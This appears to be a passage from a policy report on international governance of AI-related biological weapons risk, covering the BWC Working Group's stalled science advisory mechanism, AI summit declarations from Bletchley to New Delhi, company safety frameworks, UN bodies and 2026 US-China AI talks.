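Delegates mostly asked for study, and nearly everyone who spoke wanted a regular way of reviewing science. Apart from a regular review, they most often discussed codes of conduct for scientists, and many referred to the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a model code that China and Pakistan had put before the 2022 conference. Guthrie's reports on the sessions of August 2023, December 2023 and August 2024 contain no proposal to test, license or restrict an AI model. They also mention no delegation proposing AI as an aid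 to verification, although one of the three days on verification in December 2023 opened with a panel on the scientific and technical side of verification.

The outside experts who addressed the science sessions in August came from bodies such as the WHO, the chemical weapons inspectorate and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Delegates mostly asked them how their organisations choose topics, appoint advisers and pay for advice. These were sensible questions for people designing an advisory body, but delegates could not learn much from the answers about what an AI model can do.

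The three days on scientific developments included long pauses because the schedule allowed more time than delegations wanted, so lack of time was not the obstacle. One plausible reason the time went unused is that diplomats had little to add about AI without technical advice, which the mechanism was meant to provide. In his preview of the session, Guthrie had used AI as an example to argue that identifying an important development is not enough, because somebody must then work out its implications for the treaty.

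### How to give scientific advice

Earlier proposals for the mechanism had followed one of two models. In the first, a small committee of selected experts examines a question in depth, as the Scientific Advisory Board does for the Chemical Weapons Convention. It can work quickly, but countries without a member may distrust it, and the treaty's budget would probably have to pay for it. In the second, any state party may send experts. This is more inclusive and costs the treaty less, but richer countries can afford to take part more often.

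By August 2023 a considerable majority of the delegations that expressed a preference wanted a hybrid, with an open body, a small committee and perhaps temporary groups on particular subjects. They had not agreed who would choose the subjects. An open body could set its own agenda, but some governments wanted an annual Meeting of States Parties or a Review Conference to set it. The choice matters for a fast-moving field like AI, because a committee that needed a Review Conference's approval could wait five years to start work.

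Guthrie found it hard to imagine the members adopting the science mechanism without the one on Article X. He attributed this to the history of BWC debates, since each mechanism could be justified on its own. Advice on AI therefore also depended on a political agreement about development aid and access to technology.

### What each group of states wanted

The BWC's members have traditionally formed western, eastern and non-aligned groups, mainly to coordinate and share out official posts. Russia left the eastern group in 2022 and declared itself a group of one. The table lists aims and proposals on the two mechanisms and on verification.

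| Group or state | General aim | Proposals in 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Western states | Most stressed the security side of the treaty. | The United States wanted building blocks for a later agreement. With Australia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, it proposed a voluntary fund for Article X projects. |
| Non-aligned states | Many stressed access to biology for peaceful purposes. | The group proposed a cooperation committee and an Article X compliance mechanism. Cuba wanted talks on a binding protocol. |
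| South-East Asian states (ASEAN) | Practical cooperation under Article X. | A Cooperation Advisory Group. |
| China | Stronger treaty machinery and more peaceful cooperation. | The Tianjin code of conduct, with Pakistan. |
| Eastern group | No joint paper at the 2022 conference. | It nominated a Georgian diplomat as a Vice-Chair. |
| Russia | Changes to the treaty's machinery, on its own terms. | A scientific advisory committee, mobile biomedical laboratories, a procedure for Article VI complaints and fuller reporting of military biomedical work abroad. |

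Delegations disagreed most over Article X. Some held that sanctions and refusals of export licences violate it, while a larger number replied that governments must be able to control materials and technology that could help a weapons programme. An agreed restriction on biological design tools would raise the same dispute. Guthrie's reports record no distinct position on AI from any of the groups, and their positions can't be inferred from these older arguments.

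At the December 2023 session, delegates held their first full discussion of verification in two decades. Nobody said legally binding measures were unnecessary, but states disagreed on whether every measure had to be binding. One delegation opposed routine inspections of industry, and others supported them. Most seemed to accept that no single technique would be enough.

Russia used procedural objections to slow several of these meetings. In August it objected when the Chair gave the floor to the European Union, an observer, which delayed the EU's statement by more than two hours. At the annual Meeting of States Parties that December, it refused to accept a programme that allowed non-governmental organisations to speak. Nearly 40 delegations disagreed with it. The dispute took up almost all of the three-day meeting, which held no general debate and settled little except the dates for 2024.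 Those dates then changed at Russia's request, with one of the working group's two planned weeks in August moved to December.

### The trial in Trieste

While diplomats argued over the form a scientific advisory body should take, the InterAcademy Partnership tried one out with the US National Academies. They used the trial to examine the benefits and risks of AI for biosecurity and for international cooperation under the BWC. The trial followed the hybrid design in two stages. The first meeting, held online on 14 November 2023, stood in for the open body and was meant to narrow the questions. A smaller group of experts then met in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024. Both meetings were by invitation only.

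The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* describes the second meeting. The organisers invited 20 online observers and 38 participants from 32 countries, covering all five UN regional groups. Peter McGrath of the Partnership chaired the meeting. The vice-chairs came from Uganda, Trinidad and Tobago, the United States and Switzerland, the two rapporteurs came from Iran and Argentina, and the science adviser was American. Peter Ahabwe, the Ugandan vice-chair, was also helping to run the official talks on science. Participants could use what they heard but not say who had said it.

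The meeting opened with three briefings. Gunnar Jeremias of the University of Hamburg set out the treaty's norms and noted that few countries regulated AI. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria described South African uses of AI to monitor pests and manage disease. Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham presented a 2023 study she co-wrote for NTI. She explained what chatbots, design tools and laboratory automation could and could not do, and noted that AI tools can summarise technical material for non-experts. Participants then split into two groups to discuss how AI might help or harm security and cooperation.

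They judged chatbots and biological design tools highly relevant to the BWC. Their most specific concern was protein design, which they thought had "immediate relevance" because methods for designing drugs might also produce toxins or infectious proteins. AI might also help someone redesign a known pathogen to cross between species. But they pointed out that AI produces digital designs, and turning one into a weapon still takes a laboratory, equipment and skilled people. They warned that attention to AI could divert preparation from older and more probable threats.

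The participants listed as a limitation that protein design tools did not scale up to anything as complex as a virus, but by 2026 researchers had reported viruses designed with AI. The participants had expected the limits to change, so they wanted a continuous review of AI in biology, perhaps as a standing item on an advisory body's agenda.

The Trieste group also discussed using AI for verification. AI tools might screen orders for synthetic DNA, help investigators trace the origin of a pathogen, or find patterns in purchases and publications that suggest secret work. If governments shared their annual confidence-building reports in a common digital form, a model could summarise them. The participants worried about the effect of monitoring on privacy and doubted that it could determine intent. The doubt about intent is serious because the convention's ban depends on the purpose of the work.

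The report of the meeting deliberately makes no formal recommendations, but it suggests a temporary working group of virologists, microbiologists, biochemists and AI specialists to assess protein design and the redesign of pathogens. It also suggests that an advisory body could help produce a primer explaining to governments what AI tools do with biological data, and it lists codes of conduct for responsible AI as a possible later subject. The participants did not propose controls on models. They recorded worries that too much regulation might harm biosecurity and that restricted access might limit cooperation.

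In two days of meetings in Trieste and some correspondence afterwards, experts from countries whose governments were hostile to each other discussed AI in detail and endorsed a common text. The Working Group produced no agreed paragraph on AI in its first two years. The Trieste meetings are good evidence that the science was not too contentious to discuss.

The trial is weaker evidence that the mechanism would work. The organisers chose the participants, the subject and the rules, and they also judged the trial a success. Nobody had to decide which governments would nominate members, who would pay, or what states should do with the advice, which were the questions holding up the talks in Geneva. The two stages also did not narrow the subject as intended, because the small group raised many of the same issues as the online meeting. A real advisory body would need a more precise question, such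 as whether a certain class of design tool can now produce a working toxin.

### The plan for an early decision

Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, Brazil's new ambassador, replaced Damico as Chair when the fourth session opened in August 2024. In his reports for that year, beginning with CBW Events' *Assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII* (2024), Guthrie again offers AI as perhaps the best illustration of why the treaty needs scientific advice. But his account of the debate mentions neither AI nor the trial in Trieste. The delegates spent about a day on science, most of it discussing the mechanism. The only paper on science published by the session's first evening came from the United Kingdom and covered advances it thought worth reviewing.

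They were moving closer to agreement on the design. Fewer insisted on a purely selected or purely open body, and many wanted its reports to include minority opinions. They still disagreed on the budget, on how to balance the membership, and on whether only a Review Conference or Special Conference could take a decision.

Bencini pressed for what he and others called an "early harvest". He argued that the 2022 conference had given the two mechanisms their own paragraphs and had urged the group to hurry. A Special Conference could therefore adopt both in 2025, the fiftieth anniversary of the treaty's entry into force, while work continued on verification and other issues. At a retreat in Montreux in November, Meyer described a proposal to start both mechanisms with provisional mandates and use the lessons in the talks on compliance. The plan had gained substantial momentum by then, according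 to CBW Events (2025).

The fifth session ran from 2 to 13 December 2024. Meyer introduced his proposal in plenary at the start of the second week (CBW Events, *Chair's proposal introduced in plenary and discussion of the ICA mechanism*, 2024). By Wednesday he had circulated another full version. On Thursday afternoon delegates received new wording for three paragraphs and expected to negotiate late into the night.

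### The objection of 12 December 2024

That evening Russia halted the consultations. CBW Events' *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (2024) gives the substance of its objection, though the talks were closed and some details are missing. The dispute was over whether paragraph 16 of the 2022 document, on the group's final report, also governs paragraphs 18 and 19, on the mechanisms. If it does, the group must finish work on all seven topics before a conference can set up either mechanism. Meyer understood the objection this way when he complained the next day that delegates were being told "to finish every item on the agenda" first.

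Russia's reading has some support in the text, because only paragraph 16 explains how the group's recommendations reach a conference that can act on them, and it refers to one report at the end. A government that cares most about binding verification could also reasonably want to keep the topics together, since it might fear that others would lose interest once they had the mechanisms. But the 2022 conference put the mechanisms in separate sections, each with its own instruction, and Bencini, who had presided when the members agreed the text, rejected Russia's interpretation. Even on a strict reading, the members could have agreed by consensus to act sooner. Russia's timing is the hardest part of its position to defend, and several delegations wanted to know why it had not raised the point earlier.

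Russia had proposed its own scientific advisory committee in 2022, and it did not present its objection as opposition to scientific advice. In a December statement, the Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) called for a "pragmatic, non-discriminatory and future-oriented agenda" and said it shared the majority's strong interest in cooperation under Article X, but its legal argument would also delay the Article X mechanism. The public record does not show whether the argument was sincere or a convenient way to stop a plan that western governments supported, and nothing in it connects the objection to AI.

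Meyer opened the last day with a speech that Guthrie considered the most furious he had seen in international diplomacy. CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024) prints it in full. Meyer warned that if the delay continued, the mechanisms would "at best" be "born old", and he thought developing countries would suffer most. Nearly 40 interventions followed, many of them regretting the lost progress. By custom, nobody names a state that has objected in private, so Belgium asked the objecting state to repeat its objection openly. Meyer then closed the session, which had not adopted even a procedural report. Russia said afterwards that it had raised its nameplate to speak before the gavel came down.

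In its official account, UNODA records that "one State party" objected to the proposal for a Special Conference, but does not name the state. The Council on Strategic Risks' *Derailment of the Fifth Working Group* (2025) treats the episode as a strategic risk that warranted renewed diplomatic attention and had consequences for the oversight of dual-use research.

In principle, the other members had a way round the objection. The United Kingdom, speaking also for the United States, confirmed that the two countries would convene a Special Conference if a majority of states parties asked for one, and France had a declaration ready for governments to sign. But such a conference would also need consensus unless its members were willing to vote. No BWC meeting had ever taken a vote, and most governments were wary of setting a precedent that might one day leave them in the minority.

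The 2024 BWC Meeting of States Parties adopted its report on 16 December, the first of the meeting's three scheduled days. It set the Working Group's next sessions for August and December 2025. Meyer's term was about to end, and no one had volunteered to succeed him.

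## AI summits and UN declarations, from Bletchley in 2023 to the end of 2026

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, between the second and third sessions of the BWC's Working Group. The BWC's members needed consensus for every step, but governments hosting AI summits could choose their guests, and they invited the companies that build the models.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

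Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the summit's declaration. They included both the United States and China, which was unusual for a text on AI risk, but not Russia. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories say they are "especially concerned" by the risks of frontier AI "in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and that its most significant capabilities could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not.

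The declaration has nothing more specific on biology. It does not contain the word "weapon" or refer to the BWC, and "biotechnology" could cover a laboratory accident as easily as an attack. Its definition of frontier AI was broader than the one in most later texts. It covered general-purpose models and also "relevant specific narrow AI" with harmful capabilities, which would include a biological design tool with such capabilities.

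The declaration set no measurable duties for the governments that signed it. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks, to build a shared scientific understanding of them, and to develop safety policies that might differ from country to country. The only commitment with a date was to meet again in 2024. The UK government called the declaration a "landmark agreement" in its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). That is a fair description given who signed, but the declaration does no more than mention biology.

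On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with several leading AI companies that states should help to test new models for national security risks. Britain also commissioned a scientific report on AI safety from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced a short declaration by leaders, a longer statement by ministers and a set of promises by companies. The ministers' statement has the most explicit wording on biological weapons of any summit declaration.

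The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) recognises that a frontier model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. It affirms the importance of acting consistently with the BWC and cites Security Council Resolution 1540, which since 2004 has required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of non-state actors.

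The word "meaningfully" helps because it excludes a model that only repeats textbook material and directs attention to how much help a model adds. But the sentence is narrower than the BWC in one respect, because it leaves out governments that might use AI in their own weapons programmes. Bletchley's reference to narrow AI, which was the clearest basis for covering biological design tools, also disappeared.

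The ministers came closer than their predecessors to setting themselves a task. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, presented this as a joint effort on thresholds, which would cover models' help with building biological and chemical weapons. An agreed threshold would have been valuable because the BWC does not define when a model is dangerous. The ministers' plan counts as a commitment on the four-step scale, though a heavily hedged one.

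Twenty-seven countries and the EU joined the Seoul ministers' statement. The list includes Mexico and New Zealand but not China, Brazil or Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley text. China, whose companies build many of the best open-weight models, therefore did not join the most specific text on biological weapons.

The leaders' declaration from the AI Seoul Summit (2024) put its emphasis on AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models and study their risks. The participants supported one another's efforts to create these institutes and welcomed a plan for them to cooperate. The institutes could in time have supplied the evidence for a common threshold.

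### Paris and New Delhi

France hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The governments' *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains no thresholds and does not mention biology. It commends Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety, notes the voluntary commitments made there, and singles out AI's effect on the integrity of information as a risk to keep working on. A note at the top limits the statement to "civil applications and use of AI only", as at earlier summits. This would exclude a military weapons programme, but it hardly explains why the statement omits private misuse, which the Seoul ministers had discussed.

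Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union signed, according to Business Standard (2025), though later reports give slightly higher totals. China signed this time, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. A British spokesperson complained that the text did not give enough practical clarity on global governance or sufficiently address harder questions of national security. Biological misuse is surely one of those questions, so Britain was partly protesting this kind of omission.

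The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). India turned the agenda towards development. According to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), the earlier summits paid attention to frontier risks and guardrails, while India was interested in growth, inclusion and sustainability.

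The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) does not mention biology or misuse. Its section on security notes that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognises voluntary measures led by industry. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in a document of a few pages. Governments also recognised that wider access to AI research infrastructure could promote the use of AI in science, and that open-source applications could help to spread its benefits. Both aims are reasonable and need little qualification for most sciences, but in biology they would also spread biological design tools, and the declaration has no caveat about dual-use research.

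The published text lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development, as endorsers. The United States and the United Kingdom returned, China stayed, and Russia joined. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later count of 91 endorsers.

| Declaration | Wording on biological risk | Endorsers | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Special concern about "cybersecurity and biotechnology" | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Build shared evidence and meet again in 2024 |
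| Seoul ministers, 2024 | A model might help non-state actors obtain "chemical or biological weapons" | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Aim to propose risk thresholds before Paris |
| Paris, 2025 | None | About 60 countries and organisations, without the US and UK | Keep working on transparency and the integrity of information |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None | 87 countries and two organisations at first, including the US, UK, China and Russia | Voluntary platforms and principles |

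The declarations gained signatories but lost their content on biology while evidence of the risk was growing. A host's choice of theme does not necessarily mean that the other participating governments had stopped worrying. Several were pursuing the subject through their safety institutes, and a declaration is only one product of a summit.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

The best evidence that the summits achieved something on biological risk comes from the companies. On the first day in Seoul, the British and Korean governments announced that 16 AI companies had made the same set of promises. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists nine American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI), Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics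 from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. China did not join the ministers' statement.

Each company agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the Paris summit. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it, and explain how the company would stay below them. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, a company that could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds would not develop or deploy the model. The text did not list the severe risks, so each company could decide whether to include biological weapons. Each company could also set its own thresholds, though it was supposed to consider outside views, including those of its home government where appropriate.

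Anybody can check whether a company published a framework on time. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of such policies, which included twelve companies in December 2025. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, signed up after Seoul. The 7 February 2025 update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that further organisations had joined.

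Six of the original signatories were not on METR's list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. METR counted only policies about severe risks from frontier models, so some of the six may have written more general ones. xAI had only a draft ready for Paris and finished its framework in August 2025. Ten of the sixteen original signatories therefore seem to have kept their promise to publish, though xAI was late.

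Three of the ten frameworks predate the Seoul summit. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, before Bletchley, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own four days before Seoul opened. All three dealt with biological weapons, and later companies modelled theirs on them. Britain had asked leading developers for their safety policies ahead of Bletchley, so the summits may have led OpenAI and Google to publish sooner, but the idea did not come from the summits.

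The other seven companies had no such framework before Seoul. Naver published one within weeks, and the other six, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs in the first half of February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit. That timing is hard to explain without the deadline. Some of these companies would probably have written a framework eventually, because customers and regulators were beginning to ask for one, but the summit appears to have made them do it sooner. A company such as G42, which faced less pressure at home, might not have written one otherwise. Most of the seven frameworks cover biological weapons, so the summit did affect how developers deal with that risk.

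The promise not to deploy a dangerous model is much harder to check. A company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and interprets the results, and the commitments created no body to hear complaints or rule on them. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, weeks before publishing details of its safety testing. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments.

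The Seoul text is a commitment on the four-step scale, and the ten companies that published frameworks have at least partly kept it. A framework becomes an operating measure only when the company acts on it in a way that outsiders can see, for example by adding a filter that blocks help with dangerous pathogens. The Seoul text deserves some of the credit where companies have done this.

### The G7 code of conduct

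The G7, a group of seven large democracies, published the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems on 30 October 2023, two days before Bletchley. The first of its eleven actions is for developers to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life. Among the risks the code lists are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, such as ways AI could lower barriers to making or using weapons, "including for non-state actors".

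Seven of the governments that wrote only "biotechnology" at Bletchley had just endorsed much plainer language in the G7 code. China was at Bletchley but is not in the G7, and a text for 28 countries tends to say only what the most reluctant will accept. The Seoul leaders' declaration referred to the G7 code, according to the copy from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

The code is voluntary, and at first nobody collected information on whether developers followed it. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, opened a reporting scheme in which developers fill in a questionnaire on how they assess risks, secure their models and govern themselves. The OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round that spring, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese firms.

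Outsiders can use the published answers to compare companies, and a false answer would be embarrassing. But the OECD does not audit the answers or fail any company. A developer can answer the question on risk assessment truthfully without revealing how well its model performs on a biological weapons test. The code is therefore a recommendation. The reporting scheme works as a transparency measure, but it falls short of an operative safeguard because it does not require a change to any model.

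The G7 returned to AI in June 2026. *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) mentions a press conference at which the Trump administration and heads of AI companies discussed an American-led effort to coordinate global standards. Such standards could include tests for biological misuse, which currently differ from company to company.

### The international AI safety reports

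Few summit promises have led to anything as regular as the report that Britain commissioned at Bletchley, which has appeared three times. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, where ministers welcomed it and asked for a final version before the Paris summit. Bengio and his colleagues delivered that in January 2025. They issued two short updates in late 2025 and a second full report in February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit.

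The experts judged biological risk to be more serious in each report. In the interim report, they found little evidence that the models available then helped with biological weapons much more than the internet did. By January 2025, they could cite OpenAI, a leading developer, which had raised its rating of its newest models' biological risk from low to medium.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which a model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. It also reports that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out substantial help to beginners. The companies acted before there was proof of harm, and the inconclusive tests do not show that any has occurred.

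The experts do not recommend policies, which helps governments with very different views take part but also means that the report cannot itself serve as a safeguard. It has still given governments much of what BWC members wanted from a scientific advisory body, namely a regular assessment by experts from many countries that a Working Group delegate can read for free. But it has no link to the treaty. Nobody has asked the experts whether a new capability changes what Article IV requires, and BWC members have no procedure for responding to the report's findings.

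### The United Nations

In July 2023, at the Security Council's first debate on AI, Secretary-General António Guterres described the interaction between AI and fields that included nuclear weapons and biotechnology as "deeply alarming". The General Assembly then addressed AI in several separate texts, but none covered biological weapons.

The Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI on 21 March 2024, without a vote. The United States drafted it and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. The resolution is about safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development and applies only outside the military domain. It warns against the "improper or malicious" design and use of AI systems, a phrase broad enough to include making a pathogen, but it is not about biological weapons. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their own AI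 capacity. In December it adopted a resolution on military AI, which is mostly about armed forces and international law.

Someone who wants a weapon and asks a chatbot for help would fall under the first of these texts, and a government that uses a design tool in a secret programme would fall under the last, but neither resolution deals with its case.

The Global Digital Compact of September 2024, a set of political commitments on digital technology, has a similar gap. Leaders covered AI in the compact, which they attached to a larger document called the Pact for the Future. In the pact's chapter on peace and security, they promised to address natural, accidental and deliberate biological risks and to look for ways to strengthen the norm against biological weapons. They did not connect AI to biological risks in either document.

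The compact led to two new institutions, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Assembly created in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year in a report that must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The dialogue is a meeting of governments and others, with the first session scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States among those against.

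Both bodies are again limited to the non-military domain. Whether that includes biological misuse depends on the user. A private person's attempt to make a weapon is a crime, not a military activity, so the panel could study it under a normal reading of its mandate. It could certainly assess design tools meant for medicine. A state's weapons programme would be outside its mandate. But the Assembly did not name biological risk as a subject for the panel, and it gave neither body a formal connection with the BWC, which meets in the same city as the first dialogue.

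American opposition limits what these bodies can do. In September 2025, a day after President Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance with the BWC, his science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The two positions are compatible, because AI can be used for arms control without being placed under international control. They suggest that Washington might be more willing to accept a biological weapons agreement that uses AI than an agreement on governing AI that includes biological risks.

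On the scale, the UN's general AI texts count as recommendations on AI safety, but they do not clearly mention biological weapons. The Assembly has kept its commitments to create the panel and the dialogue. Both could take up biology without a new mandate, whereas the advisory body planned by the BWC's members still needed one at the end of 2024.

### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

Most of the leading AI developers are based in the United States and China, so an agreement between the two could do more about AI models than a declaration by ninety countries. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of AI safety talks. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would also help Washington understand China's advances and vulnerabilities.

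People outside government had already shown that the two sides could discuss biology. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years in an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. He describes AI-enabled biological risks and cyberattacks as among the concerns both countries share.

The official agenda was less specific. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led for the United States, said before a meeting in September that the administration was open to "discussions on avoiding shared risks", according to Curi and Caputo. Bessent expected the talks to cover both open-weight models and those that companies keep on their own servers. The distinction matters for biology because a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after release or monitor how people use it. But Bessent did not mention biology in the statement,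 and the administration had rejected calls from industry to slow AI development.

Some biosecurity specialists wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to raise AI and bioweapons themselves. On 24 September, while Xi was in Washington, Nathan Paxton argued in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* that the two presidents should begin to fill a "leadership vacuum" on the subject. Anthropic had just disclosed five cases of possible misuse, and Google had reported a user who tried to write a guide to developing a bioweapon.

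Paxton, however, worried mainly about how the two states perceive each other. If China believes that the United States is trying to lock it out of an extremely powerful technology, it may start to suspect American intentions in biology too, and each side's defensive work will then look threatening to the other. The argument is theoretical, based on the political scientist Robert Jervis's work on misperception, and Paxton offers no evidence that Chinese leaders think this way. On this argument, talks could reduce suspicion even without a treaty or changes to either side's AI models.

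Kelly, Mishra and Murphy observed in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Each government then published its own list of outcomes. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list in full. The seventh item sets up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither this item nor the other seven, which cover subjects such as tariffs and drug precursors, mentions biology. The White House passage quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) is nearly identical to the seventh item, except that it calls AI "Super Intelligence", and it does not mention biology either.

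CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. The incident channel could be useful for biological risk by allowing a quick warning if an American company found someone in China using its model to work on a dangerous virus, or if a Chinese laboratory discovered that its open-weight model gave unexpectedly good advice on making one. It is unknown whether either case would count as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

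Shortly before the presidents met again, Bessent described a dialogue for sharing testing methods as well as creating the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would be especially helpful in biology, where studies are expensive and companies measure different things. They would also be sensitive, because a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon contains hints about how to make one.

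When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they agreed to draw up an action plan for US-China relations as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi called for cooperation on AI safety, while Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement would not affect a private user with a chatbot, even if both armed forces observed it.

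Vladimir Putin was in Shenzhen too. Two years earlier, Russia's objection had stopped the BWC's plan for a scientific advisory body, so his meeting with Donald Trump and Xi Jinping was a rare opportunity to revive it. The agreements that Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) highlights were on energy and nuclear risks.

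## The working group's negotiations from 2025 to December 2026

After the failed session of December 2024, the BWC's members agreed to keep Meyer as Chair for another year, along with his vice-chairs. Thirty-nine governments, including the United States, had meanwhile set out their own interpretation of the mandate in a working paper. None of this changed Russia's position, so Meyer tried a different method.

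### From the rolling text to a draft report

In May 2025 Meyer circulated a paper of possible elements, and on 28 July he circulated a rolling text, a working draft that delegates amend as they go along. According to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), which collects Guthrie's daily reports for that year, the rolling text left out the two mechanisms at first because Meyer was negotiating them separately. By December he had put everything into one draft. This was close to what Russia's reading of the mandate required, and it meant that a dispute over sanctions could now block the plan for scientific advice.

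Delegates discussed the rolling text at the sixth session, from 11 to 22 August 2025. They had two days for science but had no speakers left by lunchtime on the second. Most supported the science section, which covered codes of conduct, guidelines and regulations for research, and ways of anticipating new developments. Some said the BWC should not overlook the WHO's guidance on the responsible use of the life sciences.

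Some delegates thought it unwise that several paragraphs named particular technologies. They wanted the text to be "technology-agnostic", since a conference decision has to last for years while new areas of concern emerge. The BWC itself is a good precedent, as many analysts think it has lasted because its definitions name no technology. But the preference also made the final report less likely to mention AI or ask anything specific of the people who build it. Guthrie does not record which technologies the delegates had in mind.

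When Meyer asked delegates for their priorities, the most common answer was to set up the two mechanisms. Many also supported a new working group on compliance and verification, open to all members. Iran insisted that the group treat every part of its mandate equally. Guthrie thought this session was probably the last at which delegates could usefully have called a Special Conference, because any later date would be too close to the 2027 Review Conference.

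Meyer sent out a draft in October and then shortened it to the 29 pages that delegates had to negotiate when the seventh session opened on 8 December 2025. The cuts removed every paragraph on transparency, and delegates tried to restore the deleted text they cared about. Meyer told the meeting that he had consulted the "Friends of the Chair", the diplomats who lead the talks on each topic. Many of them exchanged glances when he said this, which suggested to Guthrie that the process could have been more open.

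Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the session that failure to agree would probably delay any new measures until 2028 at the earliest. Meyer banned general statements and had the delegates go through the draft paragraph by paragraph. By Tuesday night they had reached page 8, though the first three pages were almost entirely factual. Much of Tuesday's discussion was about where to write "can", "may", "must" or "should". On Wednesday the delegates debated for six hours and got through about another page and a half.

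At Canada's suggestion, Meyer began dropping any amendment that only one delegation supported. "Consensus here is not a veto," he told them. The practice saved time but applied only to amendments, so a single government could still refuse to accept a paragraph. When he closed the session on Friday, the delegates had reached the top of page 21 and agreed on about half of the text, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025).

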